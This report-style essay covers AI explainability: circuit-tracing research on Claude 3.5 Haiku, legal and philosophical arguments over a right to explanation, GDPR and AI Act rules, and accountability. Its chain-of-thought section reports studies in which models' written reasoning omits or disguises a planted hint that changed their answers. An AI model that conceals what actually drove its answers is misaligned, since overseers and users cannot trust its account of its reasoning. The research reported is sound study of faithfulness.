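*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applied this to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model. In the Dallas example, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce "Austin". A shortcut also bypassed Texas. To test the two-step route, the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated California features taken from a similar prompt about Oakland. The model then answered "Sacramento". This is strong evidence for the two-step route because changing the supposed intermediate step in the original model produced the predicted answer.

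Lindsey and colleagues say the method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The examples they published are successes, and even these capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. Anthropic estimated in 2025 that people needed a few hours to understand the result for a prompt of only tens of words.

The replacement also reconstructs the original parts imperfectly, with a normalised error of 21.7% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and about 11.5% for a smaller research model with 18 layers. When Ameisen and colleagues ran the smaller model's replacement without corrections, its most likely next token matched the original's in half the cases they tested. They had left out easy predictions, so the match rate would probably be higher for ordinary text.

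The corrections make the outputs match, but nobody can interpret the corrections. In one test, Claude 3.5 Haiku refused a scrambled-letter request for malware. Nearly everything in the graph for the scrambled text was a correction, so the researchers couldn't trace what had caused the refusal.

Because the method holds attention patterns fixed, it also does not explain how they form. When Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly chose 1945 from a list of possible years for the end of the Second World War, the graph traced the answer to a feature that marked the right option but did not show how the model had recognised it. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) later extended the method to explain attention patterns too.

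Like the insurer's imitation model, the replacement could match the original's outputs by a different method. This is less likely with circuit tracing, because the replacement has to match the original layer by layer and researchers can intervene to test it. Ameisen and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.72 between one feature's influence on another in the graph and the effect of removing the first feature from the original model. Their predictions of a change's effects were reasonably good a few layers after the change but much worse many layers later.

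### How much disclosure helps experts

Anthropic's researchers could study Claude 3.5 Haiku without publishing it, but outsiders could not have done the same work without the weights. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (May 2025) made the method available for popular open-weight models. Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath later discussed replications and extensions by researchers from five organisations. Publishing the weights had not made these models easier to read before the tools existed, so outsiders needed both the weights and a method for studying them.

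Some of the work is becoming easier to automate. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) used language models to label and group features, but tested this on only one model and 15 reference graphs. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026), Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues trained one copy of a model to describe the model's internal activity in words and another to reconstruct that activity from the description. If the reconstruction is close, the description must have carried much of the information. But training does not explicitly reward faithful descriptions, so the researchers checked their case studies with other methods.

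Experts disagree about how far this progress will go. *Media Monitor* (2026) summarises an MIT Technology Review report on a post by Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the AI company Goodfire, who argues that neural networks may be much more legible than people thought. For example, he found that a neuron in an early image model responded to both cats and cars because they share a V shape, though the neuron had seemed impossible to interpret. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center replied that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the workings of the best models.

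There is no agreed way to measure such a percentage, and explaining one neuron well does not show that the rest will be as easy. The priorities of two leading research teams suggest that a complete account is not close. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) reports that Google DeepMind's team moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering towards more immediate problems. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, describes a similar change at Anthropic, mainly because safety work needs help now. The change therefore does not mean that the team thinks full understanding is impossible.

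### Whether written reasoning is faithful

Many language models write out a "chain of thought", a series of reasoning steps, before they answer. People can read these steps without access to the model's weights. If the steps were faithful to how the model reaches its answer, they would make language models much more explainable with almost no extra effort.

A model's explanations of how it works are sometimes wrong. Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 and found two parallel paths, one estimating the rough size of the sum and the other working out its last digit. When asked how it got 95, Claude described the method taught in school, adding the last digits and carrying the 1. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic from human explanations but had to develop its own way of doing the arithmetic.

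Researchers can test faithfulness on a larger scale by planting a hint. They ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a particular answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint probably influenced it, and the researchers check whether the written reasoning acknowledges the hint. Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran this test in *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025). According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), the reasoning in that test acknowledged the hint only 25% of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1.

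Young repeated the experiment with 12 open-weight models, 498 questions and six kinds of hint, always pointing to a wrong answer. In 10,276 of the 41,832 runs, the model changed its answer to the one the hint suggested. Another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged that the reasoning acknowledged relying on the hint in 69.7% of these cases, with rates for individual models ranging from 39.7% to 89.9%. Larger models did not consistently acknowledge hints more often.

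In a second method, Young searched the reasoning for telltale words, then sent only the unclear cases to a panel of three language models. The table gives the share of cases in which each method found an acknowledgment. It omits the sixth kind of hint, which reordered the answers without adding text.

| Hint | Claude Sonnet 4 as judge | Word search and panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
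| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Data attached to the question contains this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone obtained this answer without authorisation | 79.4% | 88.4% |

For the professor hint, the word search counted any mention of what the professor believed, while the judge checked whether the reasoning depended on it. The gap between the two results probably means that the models often mentioned the professor but presented the answer as the result of their own analysis. A reader would then know about the hint but not that it had changed the answer.

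Neither experiment gives a fixed rate of faithfulness for a model. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's version, nearly twice its earlier result. Young attributes this to more explicit hints, a broader standard for acknowledgment and possible updates to the model. Models that were unsure of an answer may also have sometimes changed it by chance rather than because of the hint. Even so, in many cases in both experiments, the reasoning left out something that apparently changed the answer.

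A company can make its model more explainable by disclosing the model's reasoning. By a rough keyword count, the hint appeared in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young interprets the gap as models suppressing what they had recognised, although final answers may simply be too short to mention everything. Whatever the cause, someone who sees only the final answer is much less likely to learn about the hint.

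A model can mention a hint and still be unfaithful in the rest of its reasoning, and most real influences on its answers are not hints planted by researchers. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked instead for contradictions in ordinary use. For example, if a model answers "yes" both when asked whether river A is longer than river B and when asked whether B is longer than A, and gives a different argument each time, at least one of the arguments is probably a rationalisation. Models that reason at length before answering did better but were still not entirely faithful.

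Researchers can also compare the written steps with the internal ones. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) does this with circuit tracing. The method requires access to the weights and inherits the errors of the replacement model. Such checks are increasingly needed because some models now write down less of their reasoning. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps.

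### Explanation in place of disclosure

Some legal scholars worry that explanations give companies a reason to disclose less. People use "transparency" both for letting outsiders see the records, data or code and for having the owner describe them. If the law accepts a description in place of access, a company can comply while keeping its model secret. The company also chooses what to explain, and outsiders have no independent way to check what it says. The secrecy then becomes harder to challenge than before, because it no longer looks like a failure to be transparent.

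These scholars were writing about the draft EU AI Act, which required high-risk systems to be transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret the outputs, but largely let the provider choose the method. A provider could comply by supplying instructions and performance statistics that revealed almost nothing about how the model worked. The scholars compare this with the European Central Bank, which resisted releasing raw records and argued that transparency also means presenting information in a form the public can understand.

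Advocates of disclosure accept that most citizens could not make sense of a model's code. But journalists, academics and regulators sometimes can, and they can raise the alarm on behalf of everyone else. An explanation written for the public may be of little use to these groups, because they need material that would let them find errors in the explanation.

The best reply is that the danger comes from the owner's control over the explanation. If independent analysts can query the insurer's network, they can build their own counterfactuals and compare them with what the insurer tells its customers, even if the weights stay secret. The scholars could accept much of this, since they do not reject explanations altogether.

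The reply is less convincing when the owner decides who may run the tests, how many they may run and whether they may publish the results. It also does little to justify keeping simple models secret. If the insurer uses a short formula, publishing it would give a more complete and reliable account than any number of counterfactuals. For large neural networks, outsiders need explanations as well as disclosure, and enough access to produce some of those explanations themselves.

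## Whether people are owed an explanation of decisions about them

An insurer that can explain why it refused a driver may still prefer not to. Whether it should explain is a moral question, and the answer affects what people can demand of the model. If the driver has a right only to a true reason, the insurer could keep its neural network and test it with altered applications to find that reason. The insurer would probably have to use a simpler model if the driver has a right to follow the whole calculation.

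### Answering to the person affected

Coeckelbergh (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence, Responsibility Attribution, and a Relational Justification of Explainability*, starts from the idea, which goes back to Aristotle, that people are responsible for an action if they control it and know what they are doing. Coeckelbergh assumes that AI systems cannot meet these conditions, because they lack free will and awareness, so responsibility stays with the people who build and use them. Aristotle also thought that people could be ignorant of the instrument they were using. Coeckelbergh applies this to a judge who uses software to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. If she does not know how the software reached its estimate, then in a sense she does not know what she is doing when she relies on it.

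This gives the judge her own reason to want an explanation. Coeckelbergh's more distinctive argument is that responsibility is a relation between someone who acts and someone affected by the action, who may ask for reasons. A judge who cannot explain the sentence therefore fails the defendant, even if the sentence is right.

On this view, people must do the explaining, and technical methods matter because they help people do it. People rarely give each other the full causal history of a decision. They pick out what the other person needs to know, and Coeckelbergh asks only that a system be transparent enough to make that possible. Some automated systems, such as missile defences and high-frequency trading, act so fast that any explanation would come too late, and Coeckelbergh thinks society should consider whether to allow so much automation in these areas.

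The argument leaves open who may demand an answer. Coeckelbergh holds that people can be responsible to anyone their decisions affect, and mentions a trading algorithm that raises food prices. The algorithm's developer hardly seems to owe every shopper a personal explanation.

It is also unclear what counts as an answer. The judge could truthfully say, "I relied on the score because such scores have usually been right." That explains why she relied on the score, but not how the software assessed this defendant. Coeckelbergh would presumably find this answer inadequate, though the idea of answerability alone does not explain why. A more convincing objection is that the defendant cannot dispute the score without knowing what went into it.

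### Acting for oneself within an institution

*The Right to Explanation* (Vredenburgh, 2022) bases the right on what explanations allow people to do. It compares people who face opaque algorithms with Josef K. in Kafka's *The Trial*, whom the authorities arrest and eventually execute without telling him the charge or the rules. In a real case, Washington, D.C., introduced a complex, proprietary model in 2009 to evaluate its teachers. The city used the results in deciding whom to fire, and teachers could not find anyone to explain why they had lost their jobs.

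Vredenburgh thinks something is a right if it protects an important and widely shared interest from a threat, protects it better than the alternatives would, and does so without imposing too great a burden. The interest here is "informed self-advocacy", which is people's ability to influence the rules that govern them, plan their conduct to meet those rules, and challenge mistakes or unfairness afterwards.

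The right to an explanation applies only in hierarchical institutions that people cannot realistically avoid, such as courts, welfare offices and lenders. This restriction handles the case of the food shoppers better than Coeckelbergh does, because the trader has no authority over the shoppers and applies no rules to them. It also means that the right is not specific to AI, since a bureaucracy that runs on paper can violate it just as easily.

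To influence or challenge a rule, people need what Vredenburgh calls a normative explanation, which gives the rule and the main reasons for thinking it appropriate. To plan, they need a causal explanation of what generally produces the result they want. A borrower, for instance, needs to know what makes people more likely to repay loans, whereas a counterfactual about the lender's model might show only that a different postcode would have helped their application.

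The case of Kyle Behm supports the demand for normative explanations. In 2012 and 2013 Behm applied for several low-skill jobs he was qualified for, and every employer rejected him. Their applications included personality tests, and a friend told him he had scored "red", the lowest result. Behm had bipolar disorder. His father, a retired lawyer, suspected discrimination and filed a complaint with the responsible federal agency. Vredenburgh argues that most people in Behm's position have no lawyer in the family. They might learn their score and still not realise that they had grounds for complaint, because nobody had told them why employers thought the test was relevant.

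People do not always need an explanation of their own case. The Australian government used an algorithm to look for welfare recipients who had earned too much to qualify for their benefits. It spread each person's annual income evenly over every fortnight. Someone who earned 26,000 dollars in six months of seasonal work and nothing in the other six would appear to earn 1,000 dollars every fortnight, even when she was out of work and entitled to help. Once campaigners publicised this method, people could see why their debt notices were wrong without a detailed account of how the algorithm had processed their records.

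The most difficult part of the argument is the cost of providing explanations. A simple explanation may leave out what matters, a detailed one may be impossible for most people to use, and tailoring one to each person would be expensive. Vredenburgh proposes that institutions describe their rules in general terms and provide free experts to help people apply them. Caseworkers used to do this in Indiana's welfare system. After the state tried automating eligibility decisions, people received notices of "failure to cooperate" and had nobody to call to find out which form or signature was missing.

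The proposal works well for rules that people wrote. For neural networks, Vredenburgh relies partly on simpler models that imitate them, and describes such explanations as possible and cheap. That seems too optimistic, since an imitation can be wrong about the case someone wants to challenge. Vredenburgh accepts, though, that some processes may be too complex for any accurate summary. The right rules out using such a process if it distributes either serious harms or things people are entitled to, and gives people no opportunity to understand how to comply. If it distributes benefits, a more abstract explanation may be enough.

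Karlan and Kugelberg (2025) argue in *No right to an explanation* that people have no such right in most cases, or for most kinds of explanation. MINT Research, with which both are affiliated, says they consider a general right often unnecessary, unfeasible or poorly targeted. The claim that it is unnecessary is somewhat persuasive in Behm's case, because an audit might have caught the discrimination without anyone giving him an explanation. American regulators already look for such patterns and, as a rule of thumb, investigate if one group's selection rate is less than 80% of the highest rate among the groups. If an employer accepts 50% of one group and 35% of another, the ratio is 70%, and the employer may have to justify its procedure.

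Vredenburgh accepts that evidence of unfairness can trigger the duty to explain a hiring procedure, so the two sides may be closer on employment than they appear. But an audit cannot replace all three parts of informed self-advocacy. It may show that a test is unfair to a group, yet an applicant cannot learn from it how to qualify for the job, and it does not help the public comment on a proposed rule. The case for explanation is stronger for these two purposes than for detecting discrimination.

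### Robbins's objection and its catch

Robbins (2019), in *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch*, agrees that some decisions need an explanation but denies that this is a reason to make AI explainable in general. He argues that the need comes from the harm a particular decision could do, whoever or whatever makes it. For example, he would ask his daughter why she hit her brother, but he wouldn't mind if she couldn't say why she suddenly started dancing. It would be a mistake to conclude from the first case that children should be explainable in general.

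Requiring explanations from all AI systems would exclude useful ones for no good reason. When a bank's model flags a card payment as suspicious, the customer can confirm the payment, and Robbins sees no need for an explanation. This is convincing for a brief interruption but less so if the bank keeps the account frozen for a month. That difference fits Robbins's view, since the decision is then more serious.

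Robbins also thinks the explanation should go to the person using the system rather than the person the decision is about. He says its purpose is to let someone accept or overrule the output, which takes expertise. An applicant who learns that a bank refused her because of her debt-to-income ratio may not know whether the ratio was high enough to justify the refusal, while a loan officer would. But the applicant may know that the debt belongs to someone else with the same name. The two can catch different errors, so a bank that wants to avoid mistakes has reason to inform both. Robbins accepts that applicants should sometimes get explanations for other purposes, such as contesting a decision.

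The catch in Robbins's title is that a decision requiring an explanation does not need machine learning. He argues that an explanation helps someone check a decision only if that person already knows which considerations are acceptable, and that people who know this can write those considerations into an ordinary program. He concludes that machine learning should not make any decision that requires an explanation. Many supporters of explainable AI are less strict and would allow a neural network to decide on loans if it came with a good enough explanation.

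The dilemma is weaker than it looks. People can recognise a bad reason without a complete list of good ones. A loan officer who sees that a model penalised someone for being short knows something is wrong, even if she could not write a full lending policy. A list of acceptable considerations also does not determine how much each should count. A bank may know that income and missed payments are both relevant without knowing whether a missed payment should lower a score by one point or three, and it could learn this from past loans.

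Training sets the numbers in Rudin's interpretable models, but the result is a formula that people can read and check. Robbins mainly contrasts hand-written rules with deep learning, so his argument is a better case against using neural networks for decisions about people than against machine learning in general.

He is right that some unfairness would not appear in an explanation. A model that identifies cancerous moles performed worse on dark skin, although it did not use skin colour as a reason when classifying them. Comparing its error rates across patient groups would reveal the problem, but examining its reasons in a single case probably would not. *Explanation and the Right to Explanation* goes further and recommends judging automated decisions by their outcomes, because the explanations people want may be impossible to extract from the systems.

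### Whether humans face a lower standard

Zerilli and colleagues argued in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019) that demands on AI may be unrealistically high because people overestimate how transparent human decisions are. Officials often cannot say accurately why they made a decision, and they may come up with a plausible reason afterwards. When people ask an official to justify a decision, they expect to hear about her beliefs and aims, for example that she thought the applicant unlikely to repay, rather than about her neurons. Zerilli and colleagues think explanations of algorithmic decisions should take a similar form and need not describe a system's internal architecture.

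In *Living with Uncertainty*, Peters (2024) uses the same comparison to defend AI in science. The philosopher Inkeri Koskinen had objected that nobody can guarantee that an opaque model used only relevant features of its data. Peters replies that nobody can guarantee this of human scientists either, since irrelevant features can influence them unconsciously, yet it can be rational to trust their classifications. This shows that trust does not require full access to how someone thinks. But the argument concerns the classification of objects such as galaxies, so it does not settle what a bank owes a customer, who may need to appeal against its decision.

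The comparison is an objection to the view that people must be able to follow every step of a model before it may be used to make decisions about them. It is a weak objection to Coeckelbergh, who says that we should probably not ask more of those who use AI than of anyone else, or to Vredenburgh, who asks human institutions for their rules and reasons too. A double standard can also be removed by asking more of officials, and if they invent their reasons, that may be a good argument for doing so.

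Günther and Kasirzadeh reply, in *Algorithmic and Human Decision Making* (2022), that a double standard is sometimes justified. They describe two kinds of situation in which algorithms should be more transparent than people, and discuss automated transport as an example. The example makes their position plausible. If a human driver says "I didn't see him", a court learns a good deal, because everyone knows roughly how human eyesight and attention fail. "The car did not detect him" is much less informative. The car may have failed because of a visual pattern that no person would notice, and thousands of other cars may have the same fault.

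In such cases the kind of reason a person would give is not enough, and someone, usually an engineer or investigator, has to examine how the system works. The example supports giving experts more access to machines than anyone has to human minds. It gives weaker support to the claim that a bank that uses AI should give rejected borrowers a more technical explanation than a bank that does not.

### What European law requires

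Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, covers decisions that a computer makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects. It gives people the right to contest many of these decisions and to have a human intervene. Article 15(1)(h) entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Lawyers long disagreed about whether this amounted to a right to an explanation, partly because the word "explanation" appears only in the law's preamble.

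The Court of Justice of the European Union settled the point in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator had refused an Austrian woman, known in the judgment as CK, a contract costing 10 euros a month, based on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. Dun & Bradstreet told CK that it had given certain social and demographic data about her "equal weighting", and the information she received suggested that her credit was very good. An Austrian court ruled that this was insufficient, but the authority enforcing the ruling decided that the company had already done enough. CK sued again.

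The Court held that CK had a right to an explanation of both how the mechanism worked and its result. The company must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied" clearly enough for her to understand which of her data it used and how. A complex formula or a description of every step is not enough, because neither would be concise and intelligible. The company must explain the process however complex it is.

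The ruling therefore requires an explanation, and a company cannot disclose its algorithm instead. A formula as short as the lending rule discussed earlier might still count as an explanation if the bank named the inputs. The Court does not require an interpretable model. It suggests that a national court could accept a statement of how much the result would have changed if the personal data had been different, which a company can produce by testing a black box.

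That suggestion fits a little awkwardly with the rest of the judgment. "With a different address you would have passed" may be true and easy to understand, but it hardly describes the procedure and principles a company applied. It could also explain the wrong result. If the company had calculated what would change the favourable score it reported to CK, it would not have explained why she was refused. The Court says the company must explain the assessment it actually used, including why it differed from the one CK saw, which in this report's terms means the explanation must be faithful.

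An expert appointed by the Vienna court had wanted the company to disclose much more, including the formula, the value it gave CK on each factor, and a list of scores from the six months before and after hers so that she could check the calculation. The company objected that its method was a trade secret. The Court ruled that a company that claims secrecy, or wants to protect other people's data, must give the disputed information to the regulator or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the individual may see. Austrian law normally denied access whenever it would reveal a trade secret, and the Court held that EU law does not allow such a blanket rule. Disclosure thus has a supporting role, because it lets an independent body check a claim of secrecy that CK could not check herself.

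Article 86 of the AI Act extends the right to an explanation to decisions in which a human takes part. According to RGPD's *Right to explanation of individual decision-making*, it covers decisions that an organisation bases on output from certain high-risk systems. These systems include software that sorts CVs or scores credit, both examples given by the European Commission, but not safety components of critical infrastructure. The right applies only if the person affected considers that the decision harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights.

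| | GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | AI Act, Article 86 |
|---|---|---|
| Human involvement | Covers decisions by automated processing alone | Also covers decisions that a person makes using the system's output |
| Who must answer | The organisation responsible for processing the data | The organisation using the AI system |
| Explanation | Yes, of the procedure and principles actually applied | Yes, of the system's role and the main elements of the decision |
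| Disclosure of the algorithm | Not as such; a regulator or court may see it if the company claims secrecy | Not mentioned |
| Interpretable model | No | No |

A recruiter who rejects someone after reading an AI ranking would have to say how the ranking affected the decision and what else mattered. The wording does not clearly require the recruiter to explain how the model produced the ranking. The European consumers' organisation BEUC insists in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that the information must let people challenge decisions effectively, which may often require more than the wording does. Brännström and colleagues suggest that an explanation is meaningful to people when it settles the questions they legitimately need answered.

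Article 86 does not apply where other EU law already gives people the same right, so it matters mainly for decisions the GDPR does not cover. An AlgoSoc opinion piece argues that Article 86 may have limited practical effect for this reason, and because it covers only high-risk systems.

The start date of the Article 86 right is also less clear than it was. The AI Act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026, but an amending law published nine days earlier delayed parts of it. For uses such as recruitment and credit, the rules on classifying high-risk systems, and most duties attached to those systems, now apply from 2 December 2027, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* explains. Article 86 is in a different chapter, and the postponement in the amended *Article 113* does not mention it, so the most natural reading is that the right has applied since August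 2026. A company could still argue that no recruitment tool legally counts as high-risk until the classification rules apply. Until a court or the Commission settles this, a job applicant has a firmer claim to an explanation if software alone rejected them than if a recruiter approved its recommendation.

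## Accountability: what information does and what it cannot do

A rejected job applicant may receive a true explanation and still have nobody to complain to. Accountability requires someone who can question the employer, judge its answers and, under most definitions, impose consequences if the answers are inadequate. Each of these stages uses information, but even a fully informed process can end without anyone having to change anything.

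### Agents and forums

*Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, a 2007 article by Bovens about the European Union, gives a widely used definition of accountability as a relationship in which an actor has to explain and justify its conduct to a forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences. The forum might be a court, a parliament, an auditor, a manager or a journalist. The word comes from bookkeeping. In 1085 William I made English property holders declare what they owned, so subjects accounted to their ruler. Today people mostly use the word for rulers who answer to citizens.

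Bovens includes possible consequences in the definition of accountability because they distinguish being held to account from merely supplying information. Bad publicity can be a consequence, just as a fine can, and it was enough to ruin the public image and career of the European commissioner Edith Cresson. Ombudsmen who cannot punish anyone still often obtain redress for people. Other writers think explanation, questioning and judgment are enough for accountability. Fox (2007), in *The Uncertain Relationship between Transparency and Accountability*, calls accountability soft if it only requires answers and hard if sanctions are also possible.

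Bovens calls open government a very important prerequisite for accountability but not a form of it, because publishing information does not ensure that any particular forum will examine it. Putting safety tests on a website therefore does not by itself make a company accountable.

People also call an organisation "accountable" as a compliment, meaning that it is fair, open and responsive. Bovens's *Two Concepts of Accountability* distinguishes this virtue from the mechanism by which a forum holds someone to account. An AI company could have the virtue without the mechanism if it behaved well while nobody was checking.

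*Accountability in artificial intelligence* (Novelli, Taddeo and Floridi, 2023) applies the mechanism to AI and identifies three necessary conditions. First, the agent and the forum must recognise each other's authority, which normally happens when someone delegates a task and the agent accepts that it must answer for how it performs the task. Without this recognition, reporting is voluntary. Second, the forum must be able to interrogate the agent, since a person who answers only to their own conscience may be morally responsible but is not accountable. Third, the forum's scrutiny must limit what the agent can do with its delegated power.

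The condition about authority is hard to apply to AI developers, because nobody delegated the building of powerful AI models to them the way voters delegate the running of schools to a school board. A legislature therefore usually has to create the forum, and until recently few had done so.

Novelli and colleagues list four goals of accountability. Compliance means getting agents to meet agreed standards, report means recording and explaining conduct, oversight means examining the evidence, and enforcement means deciding what consequences the agent faces. Transparency contributes most directly to report and oversight. A policymaker who wants enforcement has to provide both information and the power to impose consequences.

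### Two secret scores in court

In the 2010s the school district of Houston, Texas, used a statistical score to help decide which teachers to dismiss. A private company, SAS, calculated the score by estimating how much each teacher had added to students' test results, and treated its software as a trade secret. The district did not check the scores, and an expert working for the teachers could not reproduce them. Correcting one teacher's score would have meant paying to rerun the analysis for the whole district, which might have changed other teachers' scores too.

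The teachers' union sued. In 2017 a federal judge allowed its claim about unfair procedure to go to trial because teachers had no meaningful way to check their scores. The district then settled and agreed not to dismiss teachers over scores they could not verify.

Novelli and colleagues describe any accountability relation using seven features and illustrate them with a bank loan. The table compares their example with the Houston case.

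| Feature | Bank loan | Houston teachers |
|---|---|---|
| Context | Granting loans | Employing teachers in public schools |
| Range (the conduct in question) | The algorithm that assesses creditworthiness | Dismissing teachers on the basis of secret scores |
| Agent | The bank | The school district |
| Forum | The customer | A federal court |
| Standard | Data should not be discriminatory | The constitutional right to a fair procedure |
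| Process | The customer requests an explanation | The union sues |
| Implications | The bank may revise its decision | The district gives up the practice |

In the Houston case, accountability required transparency for the teachers, who could not dispute a score without knowing how SAS had produced it. But the judge did not need to understand the software to find fault with the district. He suggested that the right remedy was to end the policy and leave the trade secrets alone. The district had relied on something it could not check, and its inability to answer the teachers' questions counted against it. A forum can therefore act against an agent because information is missing, if the agent had a duty to be able to supply it.

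Eric Loomis had less success in Wisconsin. Prosecutors linked him to a drive-by shooting in 2013. He denied taking part but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, and a judge sentenced him to six years in prison. The judge had seen a report from COMPAS, the tool for predicting reoffending, that rated him high risk. Loomis argued that he could not challenge the score because the company behind the tool kept its calculation secret.

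In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld Loomis's sentence. He could check his answers to the COMPAS questionnaire and the public records that the tool used, and the sentencing judge said he would have imposed the same sentence without the score. The court ruled that judges could keep using such scores as long as the scores were not the deciding factor and came with written warnings. These include warnings that the company does not reveal how it weighs the factors and that some studies have questioned whether such tools disproportionately rate minority offenders as high risk.

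These safeguards are fairly weak. By checking the inputs, Loomis could have found a conviction that belonged to someone else, but not a formula that gave too much weight to his age. A judge who reads that a score may be biased does not learn how large the bias is, so she cannot correct for it. Justice Shirley Abrahamson, who agreed with the result, wrote that the court's lack of understanding of COMPAS was a significant problem. The majority had turned down the company's request to submit a brief.

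The two decisions conflict less than they appear to. A Houston teacher could lose their job over a low score, while a Wisconsin judge needed reasons besides the score to support a sentence. How much a forum must know about a score seems to depend partly on how much of the decision rests on it. But this principle relies on judges accurately reporting what influenced them, and a judge may not notice how much a "high risk" label affected her.

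### From a record to a penalty

Information leads to a penalty only through several steps, each of which can fail. Someone must have kept a record, and a forum must obtain and understand it. The forum must then ask questions, reach a judgment and be able to impose a consequence.

Traceability means keeping records that let people later reconstruct how an organisation built a system and how the system reached its decisions. Suppose an insurer's neural network rejects a driver in March, the insurer retrains it in April, and the driver complains in June. Nobody can rerun the decision unless the insurer kept the old weights and the driver's data in the form the network received. An investigator would also want to know whether an employee overrode the output. The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to log events automatically and requires the organisations that use them to keep the logs for at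 least six months. For uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, these duties now start in December 2027.

Traceability does not require publication, since the insurer can keep its records sealed until a court asks for them. It also does not make a network interpretable. The log may prove that the network refused the driver on 3 March but contain nothing that explains why.

A forum may be unable to get the record. Swiss journalists wanted documents about the State Secretariat for Economic Affairs, which had awarded more than 40 public contracts without open bidding. They got the documents only after the federal information commissioner granted access. *Does more transparency improve accountability?*, an evidence review by the anti-corruption centre U4, reports that a manager then resigned.

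Sometimes the forum has the information but cannot use it. English councils must publish every transaction over £500, and reforms invited residents to judge their councils from gigabytes of raw data without help from professional auditors. Fox calls information "opaque transparency" if it does not reveal how an institution really behaves, or if it is unreliable. "Clear transparency" gives reliable information about performance, responsibilities and spending. A company that publishes a long statement of its values but no test results offers opaque transparency.

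Even when information is clear, accountability requires someone whose job is to ask about it. If a company publishes information for everyone, each reader may assume that another will follow it up. Adding more forums does not always help. U4 reports that when police forces in England and Wales had to publish more data and also answer to newly elected commissioners, the public became confused about who was responsible for what.

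Reaching a judgment is difficult when many people contributed to a result. Novelli and colleagues note that an AI system may discriminate because of biased training data, a bug, misuse, existing discrimination in society, or a combination of these. The data supplier, developer and user can then blame one another. The Houston court avoided this problem by focusing on the district, which had chosen to rely on the scores, whatever was wrong with them.

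Finally, the forum may be unable to impose consequences. A US watchdog group put a lot of work into turning public data on farm subsidies into a usable form, and the media covered the results widely. According to Fox, payments to large agribusinesses still went up.

Suppose $p_1, \dots, p_6$ are the chances that each step succeeds if the earlier ones did. The chance that a wrong leads to a penalty is then

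$$p_1 \times p_2 \times p_3 \times p_4 \times p_5 \times p_6.$$

As an invented example, if each step has an 80% chance of success, the chance that all of them succeed is only about 26%. Perfect records and access would raise it to 41%. If the forum has no power to impose a penalty, the chance is zero, whatever the company publishes. In practice, the steps affect one another. A company keeps better records if it expects a penalty for losing them, which is one reason Williams and colleagues think accountability has to come before transparency.

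Fox concludes that clear transparency can help produce soft accountability, especially where an agency has the power to investigate, not just release existing data. Hard accountability also depends on the political system and on whether citizens can push public bodies to act. U4 describes cases of disclosure leading to sanctions that fit this explanation fairly well. When Bangladesh's only supplier of textbooks missed its deadline in 2001, 25 million students had none at the start of the school year. The local branch of Transparency International investigated, and the government then sued the institutions responsible. Disclosure led to sanctions here, as in Switzerland, only because a body that already had the power to act chose to use it.

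### Accountability without public information

Under strict liability, a company has to pay for certain harms even if it was not careless. If a delivery robot breaks someone's leg, a court that applies this rule can hold the company liable without finding out what the engineers knew or how the robot's network works.

Whether strict liability counts as accountability depends on the definition. Novelli and colleagues mention it as a case where someone is accountable without being morally responsible. On Bovens's definition it does not count, because the company pays without having to explain or justify anything. A forum can still impose consequences under strict liability without understanding the system, so that part of accountability does not require interpretability.

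The injured person still has to know that the robot caused the injury and which company is liable. Liability for defective products usually also requires proof of a defect, which is difficult when the product is a neural network. New EU rules, which cover software and apply to products that go on the market after 9 December 2026, deal with this partly through presumptions in the claimant's favour. If a company refuses to hand over evidence that a court has ordered it to disclose, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court can also presume a defect if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that a defect is likely.

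Strict liability works best for harms that people can see. Unlike a broken leg, a wrongly refused loan is hard to notice because it looks the same as a correctly refused one. An applicant who does not suspect a mistake will not sue, however favourable the law is.

A regulator can hold a bank accountable without transparency to the public, although the regulator itself still needs information. Suppose the regulator's auditors examine the bank's credit model under a duty of secrecy. The bank has to explain itself, the auditors can ask questions, and the regulator can fine the bank. This meets every part of Bovens's definition of accountability, even if customers learn nothing about the model.

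Auditors can be careless, or too close to the companies they inspect. The public can only hold auditors to account if it knows some basic facts, such as who paid for the audit, what standard the auditors applied and whether the company passed. A confidential audit reduces the information the public needs, but the public probably still needs some.

People also disagree about whom an organisation should answer to. U4 summarises a scheme by the political scientist Christopher Hood, in which "hierarchists" think officials should answer to their superiors and share information with those who need it, while "egalitarians" think officials should answer to the whole community, which has a right to openness. A secret audit may therefore fully satisfy hierarchists but hardly satisfy egalitarians.

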